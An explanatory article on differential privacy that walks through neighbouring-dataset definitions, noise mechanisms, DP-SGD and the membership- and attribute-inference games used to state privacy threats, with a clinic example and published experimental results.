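# Membership Inference and Attribute Inference: Which Differential Privacy Guarantee Limits Which Threat

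## What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee for procedures that compute something from personal records and publish the result, such as counting a hospital's patients with a disease, producing a census table or training a machine-learning model. The guarantee limits how much the published result can depend on any one person's record, and a procedure can meet it only by adding randomness. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues first presented the idea in 2006 and set it out in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017). Before 2006, organisations mostly just removed names. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe two failures of that approach: the *New York Times* identified people in search logs that AOL had released, and two researchers did the same with film ratings from Netflix. Google, Apple,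 Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted differential privacy.

### A clinic and two questions

Suppose a clinic holds one record for each of its 1,000 patients. Each record contains the patient's age, postcode, occupation and the yes/no result of one test. The clinic publishes the number of positive results and some averages. It also trains and publishes a model that predicts the test result from the other three entries.

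Alice is a 47-year-old beekeeper who may or may not be a patient at the clinic. An attacker who studies what the clinic has published might try to work out whether she was in the data, which is membership inference. An attacker who already knows that she is a patient, along with her age, postcode and occupation, might instead try to work out her result, which is attribute inference.

An attacker can answer both questions from exact statistics. If the clinic reports 130 positive results and the attacker knows the results of the other 999 patients, subtraction gives Alice's. With many exact statistics, an attacker can succeed knowing much less. OpenDP's *Membership*, a worked example in the documentation of an open-source privacy library, puts five randomly chosen people from a group of 100 census respondents in a hidden dataset. The attacker sees the averages of many yes/no attributes over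 those five, and checks whether Alice's attributes lie closer to the averages than those of one other person from the population. With 200 averages, the attack recognised a member in 1 of 1,000 trials. With 1,000 averages, it recognised a member in 995 and never wrongly flagged an outsider. A five-person dataset is easy to attack, but a stronger version also identified every member of a 30-person dataset in 100 trials, given 3,400 averages or more. OpenDP then added differentially private noise to the averages, with the privacy parameter ε at 1, and repeated the attack on five-person datasets. The attack now flagged both members and outsiders about half the time, no better than guessing.

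Differential privacy does not prevent every unwelcome conclusion about Alice. If the clinic's figures show that beekeepers usually test positive, anyone who knows Alice is a beekeeper will suspect that she would too, even if she has never visited the clinic. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, count an inference as a breach only if the person's own record caused it. They give the example of a long study, ended in 1972, that linked smoking to cancer. Its findings suggest a higher risk of cancer for a smoker born later, whose data cannot have been in the study. The relevant comparison is therefore between a world in which the clinic used Alice's record and one in which it replaced her record with something else or left it out.

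### The definition

A mechanism is the randomised procedure whose output the clinic releases. Without randomness, the clinic would publish 130 in one world and 129 in the other, and an attacker who knows everything else could tell the two worlds apart at once. With randomness, either world can produce a published figure of 130, so privacy depends on how much likelier that figure is in one world than in the other.

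Formally, a mechanism $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Moving from one dataset to its neighbour can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus δ. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. When ε and δ are both 0, the output does not depend on the differing record. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random draws, so the inequality does not depend on how typical Alice is or on what the attacker knows from other sources.

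The parameter δ is an allowance for exceeding the ratio, and it must be much smaller than one over the number of records. For example, a mechanism that publishes each patient's complete record with probability 1 in 1,000, and otherwise leaves it out, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Yet on average it exposes one of the clinic's 1,000 patients every time it runs. Dwork and colleagues call this kind of scheme a "lottery" and find it unpalatable. When δ is exactly zero, the guarantee is usually called pure differential privacy.

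### Neighbouring datasets

The inequality does not specify which datasets are neighbours. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat differential privacy as a family of definitions, one for each way of measuring the distance between datasets. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) add the neighbouring relation to the notation as a third parameter next to ε and δ. Two relations are the most common in practice.

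Under add/remove, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. For the clinic, $D$ could be all 1,000 records and $D'$ the 999 without Alice's. Under replace-one, the two datasets have the same size and differ in one record. For example, $D$ could contain Alice's record with a positive result, and $D'$ a record with the same age, postcode and occupation but a negative result. The replacement could also be any other record, including a different person's.

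Add/remove is also called "unbounded" or "insertion/deletion", and replace-one is also called "bounded", "substitute" or "replacement". The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *unbounded differential privacy* in terms of adding or removing one person's data and *bounded differential privacy* in terms of changing it. Both entries come from *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). Another variant, "zero-out", replaces the record with a blank entry. Pradhan and colleagues regard its guarantees as equivalent in meaning to those of add/remove.

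Readers can easily lose track of which neighbour relation a paper uses. The 2006 version of the founding paper used replace-one, and its revision uses add/remove. Dong and colleagues define neighbours by replace-one, but explain the guarantee as hiding whether Alice is present. The Census Bureau had already published the exact US population for 2020, 331,449,281, so Kifer and colleagues interpret its guarantees under replace-one, which treats the size of the dataset as public. Most other releases require a choice, and the same ε means different protection under each relation. There are also other options, since changing the definition of neighbours is enough to protect a different property, as the thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out. Under label DP, for instance, neighbours differ only in the label, which is the test result for the clinic's model, and under feature DP they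 differ only in the parts of a record chosen for protection.

Here, a record means everything one person contributes. If the clinic kept one row per visit and defined neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one row, the guarantee would cover each visit rather than each patient.

### Noise for a count

The count of positive results needs enough noise to blur the largest change that one record can make to it. This largest change, taken over all neighbouring pairs, is the sensitivity of the statistic. The count of positives has sensitivity 1 under both add/remove and replace-one. The number of patients has sensitivity 1 under add/remove and 0 under replace-one, so a mechanism with a replace-one guarantee may publish that number without noise.

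The standard recipe for pure differential privacy adds a random draw from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric peak at zero with density

$$\frac{1}{2b} e^{-|y|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon} .$$

The noisy count follows this curve centred on 130 with Alice's positive record, and centred on 129 without it. Shifting the curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{1/b}$. With $b = 1/\varepsilon$ that limit is $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is the bound differential privacy requires. At ε = 0.5 the scale $b$ is 2, and the published count is within 6 of the true count about 95 per cent of the time. The size of the error does not depend on the number of patients, so an error of 6 is a nuisance for a clinic with 130 positives but hardly noticeable for a hospital group with 13,000.

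Gaussian noise, from the familiar bell curve with standard deviation σ, behaves differently. Far out in the tails the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit, so no finite ε holds with δ = 0. What one gets is a whole range of valid pairs. Write μ for the sensitivity divided by σ. Then, as Dong and colleagues show, the mechanism is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private for every ε ≥ 0 with

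$$\delta = \Phi(\mu/2 - t) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-\mu/2 - t), \qquad t = \varepsilon/\mu,$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. If the clinic adds noise with σ = 2 to its count, μ is 0.5. The release then satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ ≈ 0.007, and equally with ε = 2 and δ ≈ 0.00001. Two clinics could report these very different-looking pairs for exactly the same noise.

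### The guarantee as a limit on a test

Suppose the attacker knows everything except which of two neighbouring datasets the clinic used, and must decide between them from the output. In this statistical test, a false positive is concluding that Alice's record was present when it was not, and a false negative is missing it when it was. An attacker who ignores the output and guesses "present" at random 5 per cent of the time has a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.95. The output leaks information if it lets the attacker do better than this random guessing.

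Dong and colleagues define the trade-off function $T(P,Q)(\alpha)$ of two output distributions $P$ and $Q$ as the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach while keeping its false positive rate at or below $\alpha$. A mechanism satisfies $f$-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours, the trade-off function of its output distributions lies on or above a chosen function $f$. A higher $f$ makes the attacker's task harder, up to a maximum of $1 - \alpha$, the false negative rate of random guessing.

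Ordinary differential privacy is a special case. A mechanism is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private exactly when it satisfies the guarantee for

$$f_{\varepsilon,\delta}(\alpha) = \max\left\{\frac{1 - \alpha - \delta}{e^{\varepsilon}},\; 1 - \alpha e^{\varepsilon} - \delta,\; 0\right\},$$

an equivalence that *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) restates as the reason to regard the test-based definition as an extension of the older one. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives 0.864: the attacker misses Alice's record at least 86 per cent of the time. For Gaussian noise the function is a smooth curve with a single parameter,

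$$G_{\mu}(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\big),$$

with μ as before. The attacker's task is then as hard as deciding, from one draw, whether a bell curve of unit width has its centre at 0 or at μ. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7 per cent, and little protection remains.

The definition of neighbouring datasets determines what the attacker is trying to decide. Under add/remove, it is whether Alice was a patient, and under replace-one, with two datasets that differ only in her result, it is whether she tested positive.

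### Repeated releases and trained models

Under a property called post-processing, no one can weaken the guarantee by working on the output without going back to the records. The clinic may round its noisy count or set a negative count to zero, and an attacker may combine the count with an electoral roll and what a neighbour tells them, but the original ε and δ still hold. The same property covers every query to a published model.

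New releases from the same records, however, weaken the guarantee, because their privacy parameters add up. If one mechanism satisfies the definition with $(\varepsilon_1, \delta_1)$ and another with $(\varepsilon_2, \delta_2)$, publishing both outputs satisfies it with $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2, \delta_1 + \delta_2)$. A clinic that publishes a fresh noisy count of the same patients every month at ε = 0.5 reaches a total of ε = 6 by the end of the year, and anyone can average the twelve counts to cancel much of the noise. This property, called composition, applies even when the releases are not coordinated. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with overlapping patients, each running its own mechanism at ε. A patient of both has a guarantee of only 2ε.

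Adding up the privacy parameters of several releases gives a valid bound on the total privacy loss, but often overstates it. Twelve Gaussian releases at μ = 0.5 are equivalent to one release at μ = 0.5 × √12, or about 1.7, while the simple sum is 6. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the (ε, δ) parameters, since no single pair exactly describes a combination of several private releases, whereas a trade-off function can.

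Training a model is a long series of such releases. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly takes a small batch of records, computes each record's gradient (the direction of parameter change that increases the model's error on that record fastest), and moves the parameters a short step against the average. Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, proposed the private version, DP-SGD, which *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes as the most common way to train such models privately. DP-SGD first clips each record's gradient $g$ to a maximum length $C$, replacing it with $g \cdot \min(1, C/\lVert g \rVert)$. Clipping has to come before averaging so that no record's contribution to the sum is longer than $C$. The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the sum of the clipped gradients, takes the step, and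 repeats with a new batch. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still gives the update in this form. A privacy accountant, the software that tracks the privacy loss from every step, reports the total ε for a chosen δ. Its calculation depends on a neighbouring relation, and according to Pradhan and colleagues most libraries, including the widely used Opacus, assume add/remove.

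## Stating the threat: membership, attributes and what could be guessed anyway

The two questions about Alice, whether she was a patient and what her test showed, are still too vague to measure an attack against. At the clinic, 870 of the 1,000 patients tested negative, so an attacker who guesses patients' results correctly 87 per cent of the time does no better than someone who always answers "negative". Researchers therefore define each threat as a game, an idea borrowed from cryptography. A challenger draws the data, runs the mechanism and gives the attacker some information. The attacker returns an answer, and a scoring rule compares the attacker's success with what anyone could have guessed anyway.

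### The membership game

The most common version comes from Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. It has four steps:

1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks one of the n training records. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
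4. The attacker receives that record, the model, the number n and a full description of the population, and answers "member" or "outsider".

Guessing at random wins half the time, so Yeom and colleagues rescale the success rate to run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{M} = 2\Pr[\text{correct}] - 1 = \Pr[\text{“member”} \mid \text{member}] - \Pr[\text{“member”} \mid \text{outsider}] .$$

If members and outsiders are equally likely, an attacker who flags 60 per cent of members and 20 per cent of outsiders is correct 70 per cent of the time and has a membership advantage of 0.4, the difference between the two rates.

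The fresh record in step 3 comes from the whole population, so it could by chance match a training record. Drawing it only from people outside the training set would prevent this, but would give the attacker a clue that doesn't come from the model. *SoK*, a survey of privacy games by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), gives an example in which half the population has identical records. A large training set almost certainly contains that common record, so a person drawn from outside the set almost never has it. An attacker who answers "member" on seeing the common record scores nearly 0.5 without looking at the model.

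A simple attack works on many models. The attacker runs the model on the record and answers "member" if the prediction is right. The score is exactly the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data, so any classifier that overfits, that is, does better on its training data than on new data, leaks membership. Yeom and colleagues also tried a finer rule, which compares the model's error on the record with its average training error and needs a single query. Half of the candidate images in their tests were members. Of the images that the attack flagged, 87 per cent were members on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and 50.5 per cent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models overfit little.

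A model that does not overfit can still leak membership. Yeom and colleagues modified a training procedure so that it secretly added extra records, computed from the real ones with a key. An attacker who knew the key reached a membership advantage of 0.9 or more on sufficiently large networks, while accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. Comparing training and test accuracy can therefore reveal leakage quickly, but a small gap does not rule it out.

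### The attribute game

For attribute inference, Yeom and colleagues keep the sampling, the training and the coin flip, but the attacker receives only part of the chosen record. In the clinic's case that part could be the age, postcode and occupation. The attacker wins by naming the missing part, here the test result. The score is

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{A} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{member}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{outsider}] .$$

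The attacker has the model in both cases. If the model shows that beekeepers usually test positive, the attacker will do well on beekeepers inside and outside the training data, and the subtraction cancels that success. It leaves only the success that depends on the person having been in the data.

Yeom and colleagues work this out for a model that predicts a number, such as a drug dose. The attacker knows a person's true dose and everything else about them except one yes/no entry. The attacker runs the model with "yes" and with "no" and picks whichever prediction lies closer to the true dose. Let τ be the difference that the entry makes to the prediction, and let the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ for members and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ for outsiders. If both values of the entry are equally common, then

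$$\mathrm{Adv}^{A} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_{\text{in}}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_{\text{out}}}\right).$$

With $\sigma_{\text{in}} = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{out}} = 2$ and τ = 2, the attacker is right about 84 per cent of members and 69 per cent of outsiders, an advantage of 0.15. With τ = 12, the attacker correctly infers the secret of nearly everyone, but the advantage drops to about 0.001 because it measures only the difference between the two success rates.

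Yeom and colleagues also considered comparing the attacker with the best possible guess made without the model. They set this measure aside because an attacker can also score well on it by using general patterns that the model has learned. They point out that the measure they kept is flawed too, because an attacker can raise the score by deliberately answering wrongly about anyone who seems not to be in the training data.

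### Building one attack from the other

An attribute attacker is easy to turn into a membership attacker. Given a full record, the membership attacker hides the test result, asks the attribute attacker to guess it, and answers "member" if the guess is right. It flags members and outsiders exactly as often as the attribute attacker guesses correctly for each group, so its membership advantage equals the attribute advantage.

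The opposite construction loses something. Here the attacker knows everything about Alice but her result, and can consult a membership attacker:

1. Pick one of the m possible values at random and write it into the record.
2. Ask the membership attacker about the completed record.
3. If the answer is "member", report that value. Otherwise give no answer.

The attacker picks the true value from m possibilities only one time in m, so the attribute advantage is 1/m of the membership advantage. This result holds when the part the attacker knows and the missing value together make up the whole record. For a yes/no test, m is 2, so a membership attacker who flags 60 per cent of members and 20 per cent of outsiders gives an attribute attacker who guesses correctly for 30 per cent of members and 10 per cent of outsiders. The attribute advantage is 0.2, although a coin flip would be right more often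 in both groups. For a diagnosis with 1,000 possible codes, the factor is 1/1,000, and Salem and colleagues warn that constants this small make the link between the two threats misleading.

A better version tries every value, keeps those that the membership attacker flags, and reports the one most common in the population. Yeom and colleagues tested it on models that predict the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from the records of 4,819 patients, where the secret was a genetic marker. This version did better than an attack designed for attribute inference. On a model of film ratings from Netflix, no attack could effectively work out whether a user had rated a given film.

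Because of these constructions, any limit that differential privacy places on membership advantage also applies to attribute advantage as Yeom and colleagues define it. For a replace-one guarantee with δ = 0, they prove a limit of $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which is useless once ε passes 0.69 because no advantage can exceed 1. Salem and colleagues cite a tighter limit, $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$, which is about 0.46 at ε = 1 when δ is negligible.

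### Telling Alice's record from its near twin

In the membership game, the outsider is a record drawn at random from the population. An attacker who wants Alice's test result has a harder job, because they must distinguish Alice's record with a positive result from the same record with a negative one. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this difference with a game called strong membership inference. There, the outsider is a record within a small distance r of a real member, drawn in proportion to how common such records are. When r is large enough to include the whole population, this becomes the ordinary membership game.

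Zhao and colleagues prove that an attack can succeed in the ordinary game but have no advantage in the strong one, for example when the classifier's output barely changes around each training record. They also prove that any successful attribute attacker can be turned into a strong membership attacker with about the same advantage. The second proof assumes that nobody could tell a record from its close neighbours by plausibility alone, an assumption that can fail for sparse data such as visits to rare locations.

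Their experiments used check-ins from the location app Foursquare, shopping transactions and images. On the location data, a membership attack that worked well against outsiders whose records were very different from members' was close to random guessing when the outsider differed from a member in only one to three of 467 yes/no entries. For attribute inference, the researchers hid 15 entries of each location or shopping record, tried every combination of values, and used a membership attack to pick the most likely one. The advantage never exceeded 0.007. Guessing all 15 entries exactly is a hard test, but the attack did only slightly better when a single entry was hidden.

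Zhao and colleagues then relaxed the winning condition to accept any answer within a set distance of the truth, and the highest advantage rose to 0.16. This was generous because they set the distance to that of an average random guess, so an answer with 7 of 15 entries wrong still counted as a success. On one shopping dataset, the advantage under this relaxed condition fell from 0.118 to 0.026 as they enlarged the training set and the model overfitted less.

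Yeom and colleagues' attack on warfarin doses worked where these attacks failed, and Zhao and colleagues point to the kind of model as the reason. A dose is a number on a continuous scale, and a small change in a hidden entry shifts the prediction by a measurable amount. The classifiers that Zhao and colleagues attacked sort records into categories, and a person's category gives the attacker much less to compare with the model's prediction.

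### Who picks the target, and what the attacker sees

Salem and colleagues collected the games in the literature and found many that looked alike but measured different things, partly because they chose the target differently. The score describes the average person if the challenger draws the target at random, and a particular person if the game fixes the target in advance. If the attacker chooses, the score describes the worst case, because the attacker will pick someone unusual, such as Alice, the clinic's only beekeeper, who may be far easier to find than the average patient.

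Averages also hide attacks that succeed rarely but with certainty. An attacker who flags 1 per cent of members and never flags an outsider has an advantage of only 0.01, but at the clinic this exposes ten patients with certainty. For such cases, Salem and colleagues point to the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

The attacker's access can also vary. A black-box attacker can only send queries to the model, perhaps a limited number, and may see all the confidence scores or just the top answer. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, as does anyone who runs the model on their own device. The attacker may also have other data from the same population, or may have planted records in the training set.

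In the strongest setting, the attacker chooses the whole dataset and two candidate records for one position in it, then must guess which of the two the challenger used. This game restates the definition of replace-one differential privacy. Salem and colleagues show that a system that resists it also resists the membership and attribute games and, under some conditions, attempts to reconstruct whole records. The converse is false, so resisting the average-case membership game does not establish differential privacy. Differential privacy also does not stop an attacker from learning a property of the population behind the data, such as the share of patients who belong to a minority.

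Salem and colleagues also describe games in which the target is not equally likely to be a member or an outsider, as is usual in life. Suppose a clinic's 1,000 patients all live in a town of 20,000 adults. Answering "not a patient" for everyone is right 95 per cent of the time. An attacker who flags 60 per cent of members and 20 per cent of outsiders would flag 600 patients and 3,800 other people, so about six in seven accusations would be false.

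The baseline is the best success rate an attacker can reach without any output that depends on the target's record. To reach it, the attacker may use medical textbooks, public registers and even a model the clinic trained on everyone except Alice. The advantage is the attacker's success rate minus the baseline. Salem and colleagues also divide this by the largest possible gain, 1 minus the baseline, so that a perfect attack scores 1. An attacker who guesses a fair coin flip correctly 70 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.2, or 0.4 after scaling.

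### When presence is the secret

An attacker who establishes that Alice's record is in a registry of patients with one disease learns that she has the disease. Salem and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with an infectious disease. Similarly, an attacker may know that Alice took part in a medical study but not whether she was a patient or a healthy control. If researchers train a model only on the patients, establishing that her record was in the training data reveals that she is ill.

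A full census, by contrast, is supposed to include everyone, so an attacker who answers "present" for every resident is almost always right, and published figures can add little to that guess. The secrets are people's answers on the form, such as their race, exact age or relationship to others in the household. This is why replace-one suits the census figures, as Kifer and colleagues interpret them.

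Most datasets fall in between. Visiting a general clinic is mildly private, while a test result there may be very private. How sensitive membership is also depends on what else people know about the dataset. If a clinic accepts only patients referred for suspected tuberculosis, its patient list reveals far more than a dentist's.

Some threats concern several records at once. A hospital may hold dozens of records for one patient, and an auditor who wants to know whether a company used a person's data is asking about all of that person's records. Salem and colleagues describe a game in which the challenger includes or leaves out all of a person's records. This game is easier for the attacker, because many records leave a stronger trace than one.

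### When a correct guess is not a leak

Under the baseline, some correct guesses are not leaks, even when they are unwelcome. The standard example is research on smoking. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, imagine a health insurer that knows nothing about the effects of smoking until a clinical study links it to lung disease. The insurer then raises premiums for smokers and lowers them for everyone else. If Alice smokes, she pays more, whether or not she took part in the study.

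One way to judge the study is to compare what the insurer believed about Alice before and after publication. If its estimate of her risk of lung disease rose from 5 to 15 per cent, the study did her serious harm by this standard. Another way is to compare what the insurer would believe after two versions of the publication, one computed with Alice's record and one with a default entry in its place. Both would show the same link between smoking and disease, and the insurer might estimate her risk at 15 per cent from one and 14.9 per cent from the other. Differential privacy limits only this second difference.

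Kasiviswanathan and Smith make the comparison exact. Let $b[x]$ be the probability that the attacker gives to dataset $x$ beforehand, and let $x_{-i}$ be the same dataset with person $i$'s entry replaced by the default. After seeing an output $t$ of mechanism $M$, the attacker updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. The resulting beliefs with the real data and with the replacement are

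$$\bar b_0[x \mid t] = \frac{\Pr[M(x)=t]\; b[x]}{\sum_z \Pr[M(z)=t]\; b[z]}, \qquad \bar b_i[x \mid t] = \frac{\Pr[M(x_{-i})=t]\; b[x]}{\sum_z \Pr[M(z_{-i})=t]\; b[z]} .$$

Under pure differential privacy with replace-one neighbours, each probability in the formula on the left is within a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of its counterpart on the right. The two numerators therefore differ by at most that factor, as do the two denominators, so the two beliefs are within a factor $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other, which is 1.22 at ε = 0.1. This holds for any starting belief $b$, however much the attacker knows.

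No useful mechanism can guarantee the same limit on how much an attacker's beliefs change from before a release to after it. An attacker may already know that Alice smokes and lack only the general fact about smoking. Any release that reveals this fact changes what the attacker believes about Alice, so only a release that reveals nothing could meet the limit. The exception is an attacker who already knows every record but Alice's. This attacker has no general facts left to learn from the other records, so any change in belief must come from hers. Dwork and colleagues defined privacy by comparing the beliefs of such attackers before and after a release, and proved this definition equivalent to differential privacy.

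In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) call the distinction essential for researchers, but write that for a person harmed by an inference "it doesn't matter" whether it came from her own record or from a pattern in the population. They cite Graham Cormode, who argued in 2011 that a release creates a privacy risk whenever it lets someone infer personal facts more accurately, whether or not the person was in the data. If an employer turns Alice down for a job because beekeepers tend to test positive, the origin of the pattern is irrelevant to both of them.

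Defenders of differential privacy reply that, by this standard, ordinary research would violate privacy, including the study that linked smoking to cancer. Kifer and colleagues argue that removing every pattern that could support an unwelcome inference would remove what makes data useful for statistics.

The reply is convincing about what a guarantee for individuals can cover, but it does not settle whether the clinic should publish. Jayaraman and Evans offer a sensible criterion, which is whether an attacker could have made the same inference without the release. If the pattern is already public, publishing adds no risk. If only the clinic's data could have revealed that beekeepers test positive, publishing gives the attacker new information, and Alice cannot prevent this by withholding her record. The clinic then has to decide whether the finding is worth the harm.

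### Attribute inference against imputation

Statisticians fill gaps in survey data by imputation, which means predicting missing entries from the known ones. An attribute inference attacker does the same but can also use the released model. Jayaraman and Evans asked how much the model improves the predictions.

They built two datasets, Texas-100X and Census19. Texas-100X holds 925,128 hospital records, used to predict a patient's surgical procedure. Census19 holds about 1.7 million US census records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $90,000. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each, then first measured how often existing black-box attacks guessed gender, race or ethnicity correctly. In three of four tests, always guessing the most common value was more accurate than three of the four attacks, including that of Yeom and colleagues. The fourth attack did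 better, but it incorporated imputation and was about as accurate as imputation alone.

Average accuracy is a weak measure of harm, so Jayaraman and Evans had the attacker pick, from 10,000 people in the training data, the 100 most likely to have a particular minority value. This value was Hispanic ethnicity in the Texas data (28 per cent of patients) and Asian race in the census data (6 per cent). The score was the share of the 100 picks that were correct. They also varied how many other records from the same population the attacker could use to learn general patterns.

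They compared imputation alone with black-box attacks, which use the model's confidence, and with a new white-box attack. The white-box attack finds the ten neurons in the network whose activity best tracks the sensitive value and uses them as a detector. The table gives the share of correct names when a decision tree combined each attack with imputation. The last row shows the attack on a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

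| | Texas, 5,000 records held | Texas, 500 | Texas, 50 | Census, 5,000 | Census, 500 | Census, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| With black-box access | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| With white-box access | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| With white-box access, private model | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

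Access to the model gave no reliable advantage to an attacker with 5,000 records. With 50 or 500 records, the white-box attack clearly outperformed imputation, while most of the gains from black-box access were within the margin of error. The size of the gap on the census data is somewhat uncertain, because imputation did worse there with 500 records than with 50.

The model was evidently revealing information about the population rather than about particular people. Jayaraman and Evans identified the Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack found with high confidence but imputation missed, about 39 per run on average. They deleted these patients from the training data and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed.

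Training with differential privacy did not weaken the attack on ethnicity either, although it lowered the Texas model's accuracy at predicting the procedure for new patients from 46 to 30 per cent. The noise removed the model's overfitting, so it was equally accurate on training records and new ones, whereas the ordinary model had been 15 percentage points more accurate on training records. The simple membership attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model predicts it correctly, would therefore have done no better than chance.

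Whether differential privacy protects against attribute inference depends on which baseline is subtracted from the attacker's success. Yeom and colleagues subtract the attacker's success on people outside the training data, using the same model. By that measure, the white-box attack on the private Texas model scored 0.01, since it was right about 49 of 100 records it named in the training data and 48 of 100 outside it. Jayaraman and Evans subtract the success of imputation without the model, much like the measure that Yeom and colleagues set aside. By that measure, the attack scored 0.22 for an attacker with 50 records, because it was right about 46 of 100 instead of 24. The 0.01 comes from a different setting, in which the attacker had 5,000 records. There, the white-box attack by itself did worse than imputation, with 49 of 100 right against 62.

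The two measures are easy to confuse. Zhao and colleagues describe theirs as separating what the attacker learns through the model from what the population already shows, but their formula subtracts success on outsiders, as Yeom's does. Differential privacy limits the difference between success on members and success on outsiders for every attack, including those not yet devised. It does not limit how much better an attacker does with the model than without it. A patient deciding whether to let the clinic use her record needs the comparison with outsiders, while a clinic deciding whether to release the model also needs the comparison with imputation.

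The 2022 experiments used networks with two hidden layers on tables of about a dozen columns. They show that the attacks of that time succeeded mostly through imputation. Later attacks, or attacks on larger models, may extract more from individual records.

### A checklist for stating a threat

1. What is the secret: that the person is in the data, or something in the record? If outsiders already know who is in the data, only the contents can be secret.
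2. How much data counts as one person's record? At the clinic it should be all of a patient's visits.
3. Who is the target: an average person, a named person, or whoever is easiest to attack?
4. What does the attacker already know about the target and about the population? For Alice, that might be her age, postcode and occupation, plus the published rate of positive tests.
5. What does the attacker see: one noisy count, answers to queries, or the model's weights? Earlier releases from the same records belong on this list.
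6. What answer counts as success: an exact value, a near miss, a choice between two candidates, or a list of 100 names that is mostly right?
7. What is the baseline? To judge the risk of taking part, use the best guess possible when the person's record is left out or replaced. To judge the risk of publishing, use the best guess possible without the release.

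## Choosing which datasets count as neighbours

Even if the clinic treats every entry in a patient's record as secret, it still has to choose what its noise should hide. The noise can hide whether Alice's record is in the data at all (add/remove), or only which record fills one of a fixed number of places (replace-one).

### The case for each relation

A patient who is deciding whether to take part wants to know what would change if she refused. Under add/remove, her refusal would leave the clinic with 999 records instead of 1,000, and ε limits how much that can alter the published figures. Kifer and colleagues consider add/remove the cleanest way to compare the real world with one in which nobody uses her data, and they note that most theoretical work starts from it.

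The add/remove definition also protects the number of records, which matters when being in the dataset reveals a diagnosis. Suppose a clinic treats one rare disease, and an attacker knows 39 of its patients and is sure that only Alice could be another. If the clinic publishes that it has exactly 40 patients, the attacker learns that Alice is ill.

Replace-one suits data in which everyone knows who took part, and sometimes it is the only option. The Census Bureau published the 2020 national total, 331,449,281, on 26 April 2021, more than three months before it released its first differentially private tables. That total is the exact number of person records in the Bureau's confidential file. With one record fewer, it would have been 331,449,280, so anyone could have told the two datasets apart from the total alone. An add/remove guarantee covering everything the Bureau published would therefore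 be false at any ε, which left Kifer and colleagues with replace-one.

The same applies to local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own answers before sending them in. The collector can see who has sent an answer, so only the answer's content can be secret. According to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, local mechanisms such as RAPPOR, Google's system for collecting browser statistics, implicitly use replace-one.

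Replace-one also makes averages simpler to release. A clinic that may publish its exact size, say 1,000 patients, can divide a noisy sum by that number. Under add/remove, it must also use part of its ε for a noisy patient count, or find a method that avoids the division.

Replace-one still gives membership some protection. If an attacker knows that the clinic has 1,000 patients but not who they are, the attacker has to distinguish a dataset with Alice from one with someone else in her place. These are neighbours under replace-one, so ε limits what the attacker can learn. The protection fails when the attacker knows all the other patients, or when the clinic keeps publishing its exact size. If the total rises from 1,000 on Monday to 1,001 on Tuesday, someone who saw Alice walk in on Tuesday can probably guess that she is the new patient.

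Publishing exact figures for parts of the dataset narrows the neighbour relation further. If the clinic publishes the exact number of patients at each branch, replacing Alice's record with one from another branch changes two of those numbers, so the guarantee holds only for replacements within the same branch.

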